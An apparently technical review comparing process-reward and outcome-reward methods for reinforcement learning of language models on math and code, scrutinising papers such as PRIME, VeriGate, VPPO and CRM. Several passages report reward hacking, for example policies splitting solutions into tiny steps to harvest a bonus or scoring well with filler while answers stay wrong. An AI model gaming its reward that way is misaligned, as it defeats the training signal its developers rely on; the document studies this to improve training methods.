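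The paper reports these results as curves from single runs. EurusPRM also learned from outcome labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a frozen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels would have compared. Accuracy is measured on whole solutions, so a reward model could stay accurate while penalizing the wrong tokens.

### How much of the gain comes from steps?

Another of the team's experiments makes it possible to separate the token-level part of the reward from the rest. They used the reward model as a replacement for PPO's critic, so that its scores served only as a baseline. Let $v(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$. As a baseline, the reward model gives the advantage

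$$A_t = r_o(y) - v(y_{<t})$$

As a source of rewards, it gives

$$A_t = r_o(y) + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s) = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - v(y_{<t})$$

The two differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, the reward model's score for the whole solution, so their token-level terms are identical.

Average accuracy was 36.0% for plain REINFORCE, 36.7% with the reward model as a baseline and 37.8% with it as a reward. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value models. But according to the formulas, the 1.1-point difference between the two uses comes from a learned score for the whole solution, which is what an ORM provides. Gao and colleagues found that adding an ORM to the answer check made no difference. The results could disagree because their ORM was fixed while PRIME's keeps learning, or because of chance in single runs.

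The PRIME paper describes its rewards as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the added rewards to have the same total for every solution to a problem. PRIME's rewards add up to $r_\phi(y)$, which differs from one solution to the next, and this weakens the theoretical argument for the method.

The total has another interpretation. Averaged over the policy's own solutions, it equals

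$$\beta\big[\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and KL measures how far one model's distribution is from another's. The process reward thus pulls the policy away from the reference model and towards the reward model, which is a second copy of the starting model that has learned from the same answers by a different method. Some of PRIME's benefit may come from combining two learners.

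Other teams have adapted the idea. *rePIRL* (2026) also updates a token-level reward model in every iteration, but trains it using expert solutions. To limit reward hacking, the reward model's loss uses the average reward per token instead of the sum. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains its reward model on pairs of better and worse attempts, with the previous policy as the reference model. It also compares its method with PRIME on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. That comparison doesn't replicate the mathematics experiment, and the figures above for PRIME against the answer check all come from PRIME's developers.

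### A penalty used as a process reward

Process Reward Learning, which Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *PRL*, proposed in January, dispenses with the reward model. Its process reward compares the current policy with the reference model and adds this to the outcome reward. In a later revision, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, present the same kind of term as a KL penalty. Each token gets its usual GRPO advantage minus a weighted sum of log-ratios from that token onward:

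$$A^{\text{GRPO}}_t - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} d_k, \qquad d_k = \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid y_{<k})$$

Here $d_k$ is the log-ratio for token $y_k$, given the text before it. The usual KL term in GRPO penalizes each token only for its own deviation from the reference model. The sum also penalizes an early token for later deviations, because that token affects which text follows and so how large those deviations will be.

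The correction has to be applied after GRPO standardises the outcome rewards. With an answer check, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of solving a problem. Including the penalty in the rewards before they are standardised would change that objective, and the team reports that training collapsed when they tried it.

The KL penalty does not depend on whether a step is right. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the slip "28" from 0.04 under the reference model to 0.02. Its log-ratio is then −0.69, so the formula gives the slip a small bonus. A sound step that has become more likely is penalized, because the purpose of a KL penalty is to slow changes away from the reference model, whether they are good or bad.

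The outcome baselines are GRPO runs that apply the KL penalty in the usual way. Yao and colleagues report a higher pass@16 in their main large-model setting, along with more varied output and less drift from the reference model. The comparison helps show where to put a KL penalty, but it doesn't test whether scoring steps helps.

### Progress towards a known answer

Stepwise marginal information gain (MIG) does measure something about the problem. Like GRPO-VPS, it uses the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer as the solution proceeds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compute $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step $k$, and reward a step only if it sets a new record:

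$$g_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

The rewards add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value. In the pencil problem, let the probability of "13" be 0.10 at the start and 0.20 after the first line. In A, the probability then rises to 0.40, 0.80 and 0.98, but in B it falls after the slip and never recovers.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
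| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 2.28 |
| B | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

A policy can't earn more reward by lowering the probability and raising it again, and filler earns nothing unless it raises the probability to a new high. A longer solution still has more chances to reach a new high by luck.

Despite the name, the default method applies these rewards to whole solutions rather than individual steps. It standardises the totals within the group and gives every reasoning token in a solution the same process advantage, so B's sound first line and its slip receive equal blame. A version that distributes the same total over the steps averaged 64.4% accuracy, against 64.9% for the default without its self-training component. That difference is too small to show whether step-level credit helps or hurts.

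The outcome baseline is GRPO with rewards for correct answers and correct format. The main test uses Qwen2.5 models trained on a general dataset and averages their accuracy over four benchmarks, two of them mathematical.

| | Answer check | MIG alone | Check + MIG | Check + MIG + self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 63.9 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| 7B | 70.8 | – | – | 73.5 |

Without self-training (an extra supervised loss on the policy's own correct solutions), adding MIG raises the 3B model's score by 1.0 point. Replacing the answer check with MIG lowers the score by 0.9 points. With everything included, the 3B model gains 5.4 points on GSM8K and loses 1.6 on MATH-500.

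In separate runs that trained and tested a 3B model on the same dataset, the full method beat GRPO by 2.2 points on GSM8K, 2.5 on MATH and 11 on each of two science sets. These larger gains are surprising, because both reward terms are standardised and the process term has a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for the outcome term. All accuracies on the science sets are whole numbers, which is consistent with tests of about 100 problems. If so, the 11-point gain on the Chinese set is 1.6 standard errors. Wang and colleagues ran each setting once and call their comparisons descriptive.

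MIG needs only extra scoring passes with the existing policy, which lengthened each training step by 7% in a timing test on the 3B model, compared with 28% for PRIME. But MIG's gain of about one point leaves less room for error in the estimate, and a slightly unlucky pair of seeds would be enough to erase it.

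## Do step scores help when the final answer overrules them?

One way to limit the damage from a scorer's errors is to retrain it alongside the policy. Another is to keep the scorer fixed and restrict where its scores count, so that a wrong solution can never receive a higher reward than a right one to the same problem.

### Four solutions to the pencil problem

Suppose the policy writes four solutions. A has no errors, and B has the slip in step 2. C contains the two errors that cancel, so it still reaches the correct answer, 13. D makes three correct calculations but stops at 8, leaving out the 5 pencils each class already had. The first two rows of the table give the answer check and an invented average step score, and the other rows give the advantages under five rules.

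| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average step score | 0.955 | 0.355 | 0.400 | 0.953 |
| *Advantage:* answer check alone | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | +1.30 | −1.37 | −0.44 | +0.51 |
| Scores centred among wrong solutions | +1.96 | −1.30 | +1.40 | −0.70 |
| Scores for right solutions only | +1.30 | −0.97 | +0.65 | −0.97 |
| Scores only when all solutions fail | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

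The weighted sum gives 80% of the weight to the step scores and 20% to the answer check. It makes the wrong answer, D, more likely and the right answer, C, less likely, because D's steps score higher. D outranks C whenever the step scores have more than about 64% of the weight. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 80/20 weighting as a baseline. On three starting models, this baseline averaged 1.4 to 3.1 points below GRPO with the answer check alone.

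The last three rules all keep A and C above B and D.

### Ranking wrong solutions against each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores mainly to separate solutions with the same result. Their method, PROGRS, computes the usual GRPO advantage from the answer check and adds a process bonus:

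$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if solution } i \text{ is right} \\ S_i - \mu_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_i$ is the solution's process score and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong solutions in the group. The table uses λ = 1. D scores higher than the average wrong solution, so its penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.70, while B's grows to −1.30. In a group of eight with a single right answer, each wrong solution starts at −0.38, so one that scores 0.5 above their average ends up at +0.12. Training can therefore still make a wrong solution more likely, though it reinforces the right one more strongly.

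$S_i$ averages the PRM's step scores for a solution into a single number, with a penalty where the scores fluctuate within a window of three steps. Every token of a solution gets the same advantage, so PROGRS ranks whole solutions and doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with only the answer check as its reward. With eight solutions per problem, PROGRS averaged 35.6% over six benchmarks and DAPO 30.7%. On MATH-500 the scores were 74.9% and 68.4%, a gap of 2.3 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. Each figure averages ten seeds, but one caption refers to "evaluation runs", so each figure may come from a single trained policy.

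PROGRS did not keep its lead with a 7-billion-parameter policy. It scored 4.2 points higher than the better DAPO run on MATH-500 but 9 points lower on AMC, and its six-benchmark average was lower (42.1% against 42.6%).

Some of the gain on the smaller model may have little to do with the quality of the scores. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ leaves the average update unchanged, as subtracting a baseline normally does. But a baseline has this property only if it applies to all solutions. Let $K$ be the group size and $p$ the policy's chance of a right answer. The probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, so for the wrong ones alone

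$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(o_i)\Big] = -K\,\nabla p$$

Subtracting $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ from their scores therefore adds about $\lambda\, \mu_{\text{wrong}} K\, \nabla p$ to the average update. This term pushes the model further towards right answers, which the answer check already rewards.

A scorer that gave every solution the same score would provide this push too, because right solutions would get a constant bonus and wrong ones would get 0. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured an average PRM score of 0.56 among wrong solutions, so the push may be substantial, depending on λ. A run with constant scores, or DAPO with a heavier weight on the answer check, would show how much of the lead the push explains, but the paper includes neither.

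The ablations fit both explanations. Without centring, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 67.8%, slightly below DAPO. This could be because raw scores are a misleading training signal, or because the extra push towards right answers had produced the gain. Removing the penalty for jumpy scores while keeping the centring lowered accuracy to 71.8%. This is better evidence that the scores themselves matter, because the push towards right answers remained.

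The team also tried other ways of using the PRM with four solutions per problem. Subtracting the whole group's average score gave 63.8% on MATH-500, and discarding solutions with erratic scores gave 63.0%. (PROF, a related method, filters by whether step scores and answers agree.) PROGRS reached 74.1% with the same group size. The team didn't run four solutions with only the answer check, so it isn't clear whether the alternatives lowered accuracy or just failed to raise it.

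### Rewarding the reasoning only when the program works

In programming, tests replace the answer check. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a program 1 point if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A program that passes also earns a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning written before it. Under this rule, A in the pencil example earns 1.955, C earns 1.4, and B and D earn nothing, however good their steps look. An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.

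The score covers the whole reasoning at once, so it is not strictly a step reward. To train the scorer without human labels, the team had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and one with deliberate flaws. The scorer learned to score the better version in each pair higher. On 219 pairs that people had checked, it picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

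The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, trained on 24,000 programming problems. The baseline was GRPO with rewards for passing the tests and for correct format.

| | GRPO | With reasoning score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7B, average of nine scores | 54.9 | 58.5 | +3.6 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 32.5 | 36.1 | +3.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three tests | 48.0 | 51.5 | +3.5 |

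All three results improved, but the individual tests are small. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, which would mean that the 7B policy solved seven more with the reasoning score and Qwen3-4B solved six more. In mathematics, the MATH-500 score didn't change, and two additional AIME problems account for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained.

The gate made a clear difference. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score to every program's reward, including programs that failed, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while accuracy on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict gate. Both comparisons covered only the first 500 steps.

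The scores also let the policy learn from groups in which every program passes, which plain GRPO cannot use. This could help even if the scores were poor, but more varied rewards do not guarantee better results. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a reward based on the share of tests passed with one that is either 1 or 0. Among the groups whose pass rates varied, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, yet the pass-rate reward did not improve final accuracy.

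A constant score would be an uninformative control for this design. Correct programs would earn, say, 1.5 instead of 1, and standardising would turn this back into ordinary GRPO, apart from the small effect of the format reward. Random scores would be more informative because they would also produce updates in groups where every program passes, but the main experiments don't include such a run. The closest experiment replaced the scorer with Skywork-Reward, a general reward model, and kept the gate. It did worse over the first 500 steps, which suggests that the content of the scores matters.

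### Step scores when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies the gate in the opposite place. It uses the PRM only when every solution in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong solutions, the method is identical to GRPO with the answer check. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every sampled solution was wrong on 45.6% of the MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

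For such a group, VeriGate gives step $j$ of solution $i$ the sum of the PRM's scores from there on, then standardises all the sums in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

The next table applies this to a group of only B and D, where D's three lines score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
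| B, sum | 1.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B, advantage | +0.31 | −0.74 | −0.95 | −1.11 |
| D, sum | 2.86 | 1.89 | 0.94 | – |
| D, advantage | +1.87 | +0.82 | −0.21 | – |

The rule penalises B's slip and rewards most of D, which is sensible because D needs only one more line. But it gives D's correct last calculation a negative advantage just because no steps follow it.

This can also reward padding. Unlike DeepSeekMath, VeriGate adds up the scores before standardising them, so every positive score raises the sums of all earlier steps. If B continued with twenty filler lines, each scored 0.2, the sum for its slip would rise from 0.45 to 4.45. That is above every sum in D and above the group's average, so training would make the slip more likely.

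Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the sums in a group shift by the same amount or scale by the same positive factor. The proof doesn't rule out padding, which raises some sums more than others. It also doesn't cover a PRM that overrates every step by 0.1, because that adds 0.1 to each sum for every remaining step, so sums with more steps remaining rise more.

The 1.5B model and a 7B model were trained on MATH with eight solutions per problem. The next table shows the 1.5B model's accuracies averaged over six benchmarks.

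| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answer check | 24.8 |
| DAPO, answer check | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, answer check | 26.6 |
| PRM score for the whole solution, always on | 10.0 |
| PRM score for the whole solution, only when all fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rule, always on | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

VeriGate beats GRPO by an average of 3.0 points with the 1.5B model and 1.6 points with the 7B model. The abstract's figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which exaggerate small differences on small tests. For example, the 7B policy solved three AIME problems instead of two, which counts as a 50% gain. With the 1.5B model, 2.1 of the 3.0 points come from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

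Dr. GRPO, which changes only GRPO's normalisation and uses no step scores, gains 1.8 points over GRPO, compared with VeriGate's 3.0. It also beats VeriGate on MATH-500, 44.4% to 41.6%. Giving every token the same gated PRM score gains 1.9 points, so assigning credit to individual steps adds about 1.1. These are single results, and differences of about a point could easily be chance. Removing the gate has a much larger effect, as both ways of using the PRM then score below GRPO.

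Since VeriGate and GRPO treat mixed groups identically, any true gain must start with updates on groups where every response fails. DAPO replaces unanimous groups with new ones and did no better than GRPO here, so having more usable groups is probably not the whole explanation. It is unclear whether the PRM has to judge the steps well. With a constant step score, VeriGate's advantages would depend only on how many steps remain, so a run with constant scores would show how much of the effect comes from position and length. The paper doesn't report that run or one with random scores.

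In another experiment, the team trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed in every attempt after one pass of GRPO. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 35.0% with VeriGate, 36.4% with a single PRM score per solution and 20.0% with GRPO. Yet in all three runs, the policy still failed almost all of its training problems. The PRM improved performance on easier problems without teaching the policy to solve the hard ones, perhaps by encouraging general habits such as organising solutions clearly.

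Agrawal and colleagues also scored the resulting solutions with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in this training. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.14, and those from training on a single PRM score averaged 0.03. The order was reversed under the PRM used in training, where VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and the others 0.51. VeriGate's policy had therefore overfit less to the training PRM.

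### Sparing the steps before the first error

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses the PRM more narrowly, to find the first error in a wrong solution. Correct solutions earn 1 as usual, whatever their steps look like. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the first error have a return of 0.5 and the rest have 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average return, computed by averaging over the tokens in each solution and then across solutions, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

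The first error is the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. In B this is the slip, so if the lines are equally long, the solution's average return is 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.125. D has no step below 0.8. VPPO then gives the solution no bonus at all, which is a useful precaution against wrong solutions that look convincing. The average for the four solutions is 0.53, and the advantages are:

| | Before the first error | From the error on |
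|---|---|---|
| A and C (right) | +0.47 | – |
| B | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| D (no error found) | – | −0.53 |

B's correct first line receives almost no penalty. When every solution in a group fails, the average is much lower, so a good beginning gets a positive advantage. VPPO therefore provides a training signal in these groups, where GRPO provides none.

It is easier to check whether a PRM finds one error than whether it scores every step correctly. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known errors, the PRM found the right step 63% of the time, stopped too early 25% of the time, and stopped too late only 7% of the time. Stopping too late would reward a mistake, but stopping too early does little harm because it just shortens the beginning of the solution that earns the bonus.

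Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on MATH and averaged accuracy over 16 samples per problem on eight benchmarks.

| | GRPO | VPPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 44.8 | +1.9 |

VPPO was ahead in 21 of 24 comparisons, but on the larger tests (MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench) its average gain across the three models was only 0.4 points. Most of the remaining gain came from competition sets with a few dozen problems. The chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts also rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points.

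The GRPO baseline divides by the standard deviation and VPPO doesn't, so these margins combine the effect of the step scores with the effect of dropping the division, which the team examines separately in an appendix. The main comparison lacks two useful controls. The ideal baseline would be GRPO without the division, because VPPO would reduce to it if the PRM gave every step the same score and so found either no error or an error in the first step. The other control would place the "first error" at random. Early steps are less likely to come after a mistake, so sparing the beginning of a wrong solution could help even without knowing where the error is.

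Liu and colleagues motivate the method with an experiment on 30 AIME problems. A policy failed all 32 attempts at eight of them, but solved each of the eight at least once when it continued from the good beginnings of its failed solutions. The second test allowed 32 continuations from each beginning, or up to 1,024 attempts per problem, so some of these successes may come from the extra attempts.

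### What the policy can still exploit

These gates prevent the worst failures described in earlier sections, in which policies got high scores for filler or greetings while their answers were wrong. Under ReCode's rule, a response with a wrong answer gets no reward for its reasoning. Under the other rules, it may still get some reward, but a correct solution in the same group always gets more.

The guarantee applies to individual solutions, so a policy can still raise its expected reward by choosing a less reliable method. Suppose one way of writing programs works 90% of the time and gets a reasoning score of 0.2, while another works 60% of the time and scores 0.9. Under ReCode's rule, their expected rewards are 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14, so the less reliable method is rewarded more. A smaller weight on the reasoning score would reduce this risk. Similarly, under VPPO, a policy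 that always writes a safe opening and then fails gets 0.5, more than one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake in the first line.

During training, VPPO's policies learned to exploit the bonus by splitting their work into many small steps, so that less correct text shared a step with the error and more of it earned the bonus. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the bonus from the last part of the good beginning, a stretch as long as the problem statement. A short solution like B would then lose its bonus entirely. The change stopped the growth in the number of steps and raised the 4B base model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%. They chose this length from three alternatives using the same benchmarks, so the one-point improvement is probably somewhat inflated.

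When every program in a ReCode group passes, as can happen on easy problems, only the reasoning scores and any differences in format determine the update. Standardising the rewards then magnifies small differences in the reasoning scores, as it does with an ORM's scores. A policy can therefore earn more reward by writing its reasoning in whatever style scores highest, as long as its programs still work.

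None of the gates corrects the answer check's mistakes. Solution C reaches the right answer only because two errors cancel, but VPPO and all three gated rules in the first table still make it more likely. ReCode's rule gives it only half as much credit as A. VeriGate and VPPO never apply the PRM to a right solution in a mixed group, so they would also give full credit to the very long, repetitive solutions with correct answers that preceded one of PURE's collapses.

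## Does a more accurate step scorer change the result?

Poor step labels are an obvious possible explanation for the weak results so far. If they are the cause, replacing only the scorer should change the result. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* by training the same policy separately with each of seven PRMs and with the answer check alone.

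### Seven scorers for one policy

The policy was Qwen3-4B. Every run made one pass over the same 8,000 problems, with eight solutions per problem and no KL penalty. As in VeriGate, the PRM's scores counted only when all eight solutions failed, and the answer check decided every other group. Gan and colleagues standardised the step scores within the group and gave each token the score of its own step, without adding later ones. (VeriGate without this adding-up beat GRPO by only 0.5 points in Agrawal and colleagues' tests.)

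The scorers differ mainly in what they learned from. The supervised PRM learned only from human step labels, a random fifth of PRM800K. The outcome value model (OVM) had no human labels. It took the final result of a solution as the label for every step, as Havrilla and colleagues' step-scoring ORM did. Four scorers used both kinds of label:

- The joint-supervised PRM also learned to predict the outcome at the last step.
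- The pseudo-label PRM filled in missing step labels with its own confident guesses.
- The conditional reward model (CRM) estimated where the first error occurs.
- RSP is Gan and colleagues' own method.

The seventh, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, is a public 7-billion-parameter model that learned from many more step labels. The table shows accuracy in percent after training.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Olympiad | Minerva | AMC | AIME | Average | Without AIME |
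|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 92.5 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 59.2 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, answer check | 94.2 | 88.2 | 59.6 | 40.2 | 72.3 | 23.3 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| Supervised PRM | 92.3 | 83.4 | 54.8 | 38.2 | 68.3 | 16.7 | 59.0 | 67.4 |
| OVM | 92.6 | 86.2 | 58.4 | 37.6 | 71.3 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 93.8 | 86.8 | 59.8 | 39.8 | 68.3 | 31.1 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| Pseudo-label PRM | 92.6 | 85.8 | 57.3 | 35.8 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
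| Joint-supervised PRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 59.8 | 38.2 | 70.0 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 69.5 |
| CRM | 92.5 | 86.2 | 57.3 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 61.1 | 68.6 |
| RSP | 92.9 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 39.3 | 72.5 | 38.9 | 65.4 | 70.7 |

RSP's average is 2.4 points higher than the answer check's. Two other PRMs score about the same as the answer check, and four score lower. But RSP's lead comes entirely from AIME. On the other five tests, the answer check has the highest average.

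The paper describes its accuracies as averages over 16 attempts. But every AIME figure is a multiple of 1/90 and every MATH-500 figure a multiple of 1/500, which suggests one attempt at each of 90 AIME problems and 500 MATH-500 problems. If so, RSP solved 35 AIME problems and GRPO solved 21. This difference is 2.3 standard errors, but it is the largest of six differences.

The choice of scorer seems to matter. The seven PRMs finish in the same order with and without AIME, and the best is 6.4 points above the worst (3.3 without AIME). The supervised PRM left the policy slightly below its starting average, although the answer check still decided every group with a correct solution. Standardising probably contributes to this, because it turns even a poor PRM's scores into full-sized updates.

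Poor labels may therefore explain why some process rewards hurt performance. There is much less evidence that good labels make process rewards better than outcome rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the best of the seven step scorers at finding errors, gains 0.3 points over GRPO, but scores 1.2 points below it when AIME is excluded.

### A scorer that allows for repairs

A solution can contain an error and later correct it. RSP (Reasoning State Propagation) models this with two probabilities per step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that step $t$ spoils a sound solution, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes a faulty one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution is sound after step $t$, then

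$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

with $p_0 = 1$. This $p_t$ is the step's score. In the pencil problem, suppose the first line leaves the score at 0.98. The slip, with a break probability of 0.90 and a repair probability of 0.05, lowers it to 0.10. If the next line carries on from 28 ($\alpha$ = 0.05, $\beta$ = 0.05), the score stays low at 0.14. If it rechecks the subtraction instead ($\beta$ = 0.90), the score returns to 0.91.

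Training pushes $p_t$ towards the human label wherever one exists. For solutions with only an outcome label, it pushes the last score towards that label. Because the last score depends on all earlier probabilities, the outcome label also trains them. When a solution reaches the right answer after an apparent error, the model learns that some later step must have repaired the error.

In the trained model, however, this link between steps is weak. Raising the previous score from 0 to 1 raises the next one by $1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$, which has a median of only 0.09, so RSP scores most steps almost independently of the previous score.

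The ablations also leave the source of the gain uncertain. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the policy's average from 65.4% to 63.2%, and stopping the outcome loss from reaching earlier steps lowered it to 64.2%. The amount of outcome data made a similar difference. The policy averaged about 63.2%, the same as plain GRPO, with equal numbers of outcome-labelled and step-labelled solutions, and about 65.8% with nine times as many outcome-labelled solutions as step-labelled ones. AIME alone moved the average by 2.6 points in the main comparison, so any of these differences could be partly due to chance.

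### One scorer, two verdicts

CRM was 1.9 points worse than the answer check in Gan and colleagues' test, but in *Linking Process to Outcome*, which introduced it, it was clearly better. CRM estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ contains the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability of no such error in the whole solution, and the reward for one step, are

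$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t), \qquad r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

The rewards add up to $\log S_T$. They are never positive, so adding filler can't raise the total. If the four lines of solution B have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, their rewards are −0.02, −2.30, −0.05 and −0.05.

The paper derives this reward from potential-based shaping, but its total differs between solutions, as it does with PRIME, so shaping's guarantee doesn't apply. Without an answer check, the policy learns to maximise the scorer's confidence in the solution.

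CRM trained its scorer on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The outcome baseline trained the same model with the answer check as its only reward. In the table, the larger tests are MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, and the smaller ones are AMC and two years of AIME.

| Reward | Larger tests | Smaller tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 50.9 | 36.4 | 43.7 |
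| Ordinary PRM | 46.8 | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| CRM | 52.4 | 44.7 | 48.5 |
| CRM without the logarithm | 45.5 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Answer check + CRM | 55.2 | 44.1 | 49.7 |

Adding CRM to the answer check raised scores by more than 4 points on each of the three larger tests. The gap on MATH-500 is only 1.6 standard errors, but a consistent gain across the three tests is better evidence than a lead that depends on AIME. The baseline also looks reasonable, averaging 49.1% on the five tests the two papers share, against 48.3% for PURE's answer-check run from the same starting model.

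The two groups used CRM in very different ways:

| | CRM's developers | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Automatic, from Math-Shepherd | Human step labels plus outcome labels |
| Policy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| MATH-500 with answer check | 76.2 | 88.2 |
| When the scores count | In every group | Only when all solutions fail |
| Step reward | $\log(1-h_t)$, with later rewards added | PRM score, standardised, nothing added |
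| Algorithm | RLOO, 4 solutions per problem | Dr. GRPO, 8 solutions per problem |
| Against answer check | +4.9 alone, +6.0 together | −1.9 |

The form of the reward may well explain the reversal. When CRM's developers kept the same scorer but rewarded steps with $1-h_t$ instead of its logarithm, average accuracy fell from 48.5% to 36.8%. Four of the six accuracies for that run are identical to those of another variant in the same table, so the table may contain a copying error. Gan and colleagues describe using each PRM's score directly, which suggests that they left out the logarithm too.

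The gate could also be responsible. In the original CRM experiments, CRM ranked right solutions against wrong ones, whereas Gan and colleagues used it only to rank wrong solutions. Qwen3-4B was the stronger policy, so it may have had less room to improve. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

### Two scorers with narrower evidence

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, wanted scores that change more smoothly from step to step. Their PRM uses temporal-difference learning, which trains a step's score to agree with later scores. With a look-ahead of one step, the target is

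$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is a reward based on the step's label and length, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the PRM's next score and $\gamma$ is a discount. The method then limits the target to between 0 and 1. A correct step has a reward of at least 1, so its target is always exactly 1, and later scores affect only the targets of wrong steps. Longer look-aheads, such as the three steps in the reinforcement learning runs, don't have this limitation.

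Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with a reward that combined one PRM score per solution, weighted 0.2, with the answer check, weighted 0.8. Every token in a solution received the same advantage, so the experiment tests a learned score for the whole solution rather than step-level credit. Gao and colleagues had found that adding a whole-solution score from an ORM made no difference.

The outcome baseline was GRPO with the answer check on the same 2,500 problems. The next table gives the average accuracy of seven policies across MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME and AMC. The last column covers only the first three benchmarks, which are larger.

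| Policy | Answer check | Check + TDRM | Difference | Difference, larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.7 | 10.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.3 | 23.8 | +0.5 | −2.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.8 | 41.8 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 75.0 | 76.7 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.8 | 36.6 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.9 | 47.6 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 43.2 | 49.7 | +6.5 | +3.4 |

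(The paper prints 10.8 for TDRM in the first row, but the five accuracies average 10.6.)

TDRM leads by 1.9 points on average but trails by 0.4 points on the larger tests. Its lead comes from solving 13 more AIME problems and 12 more AMC problems across all seven policies.

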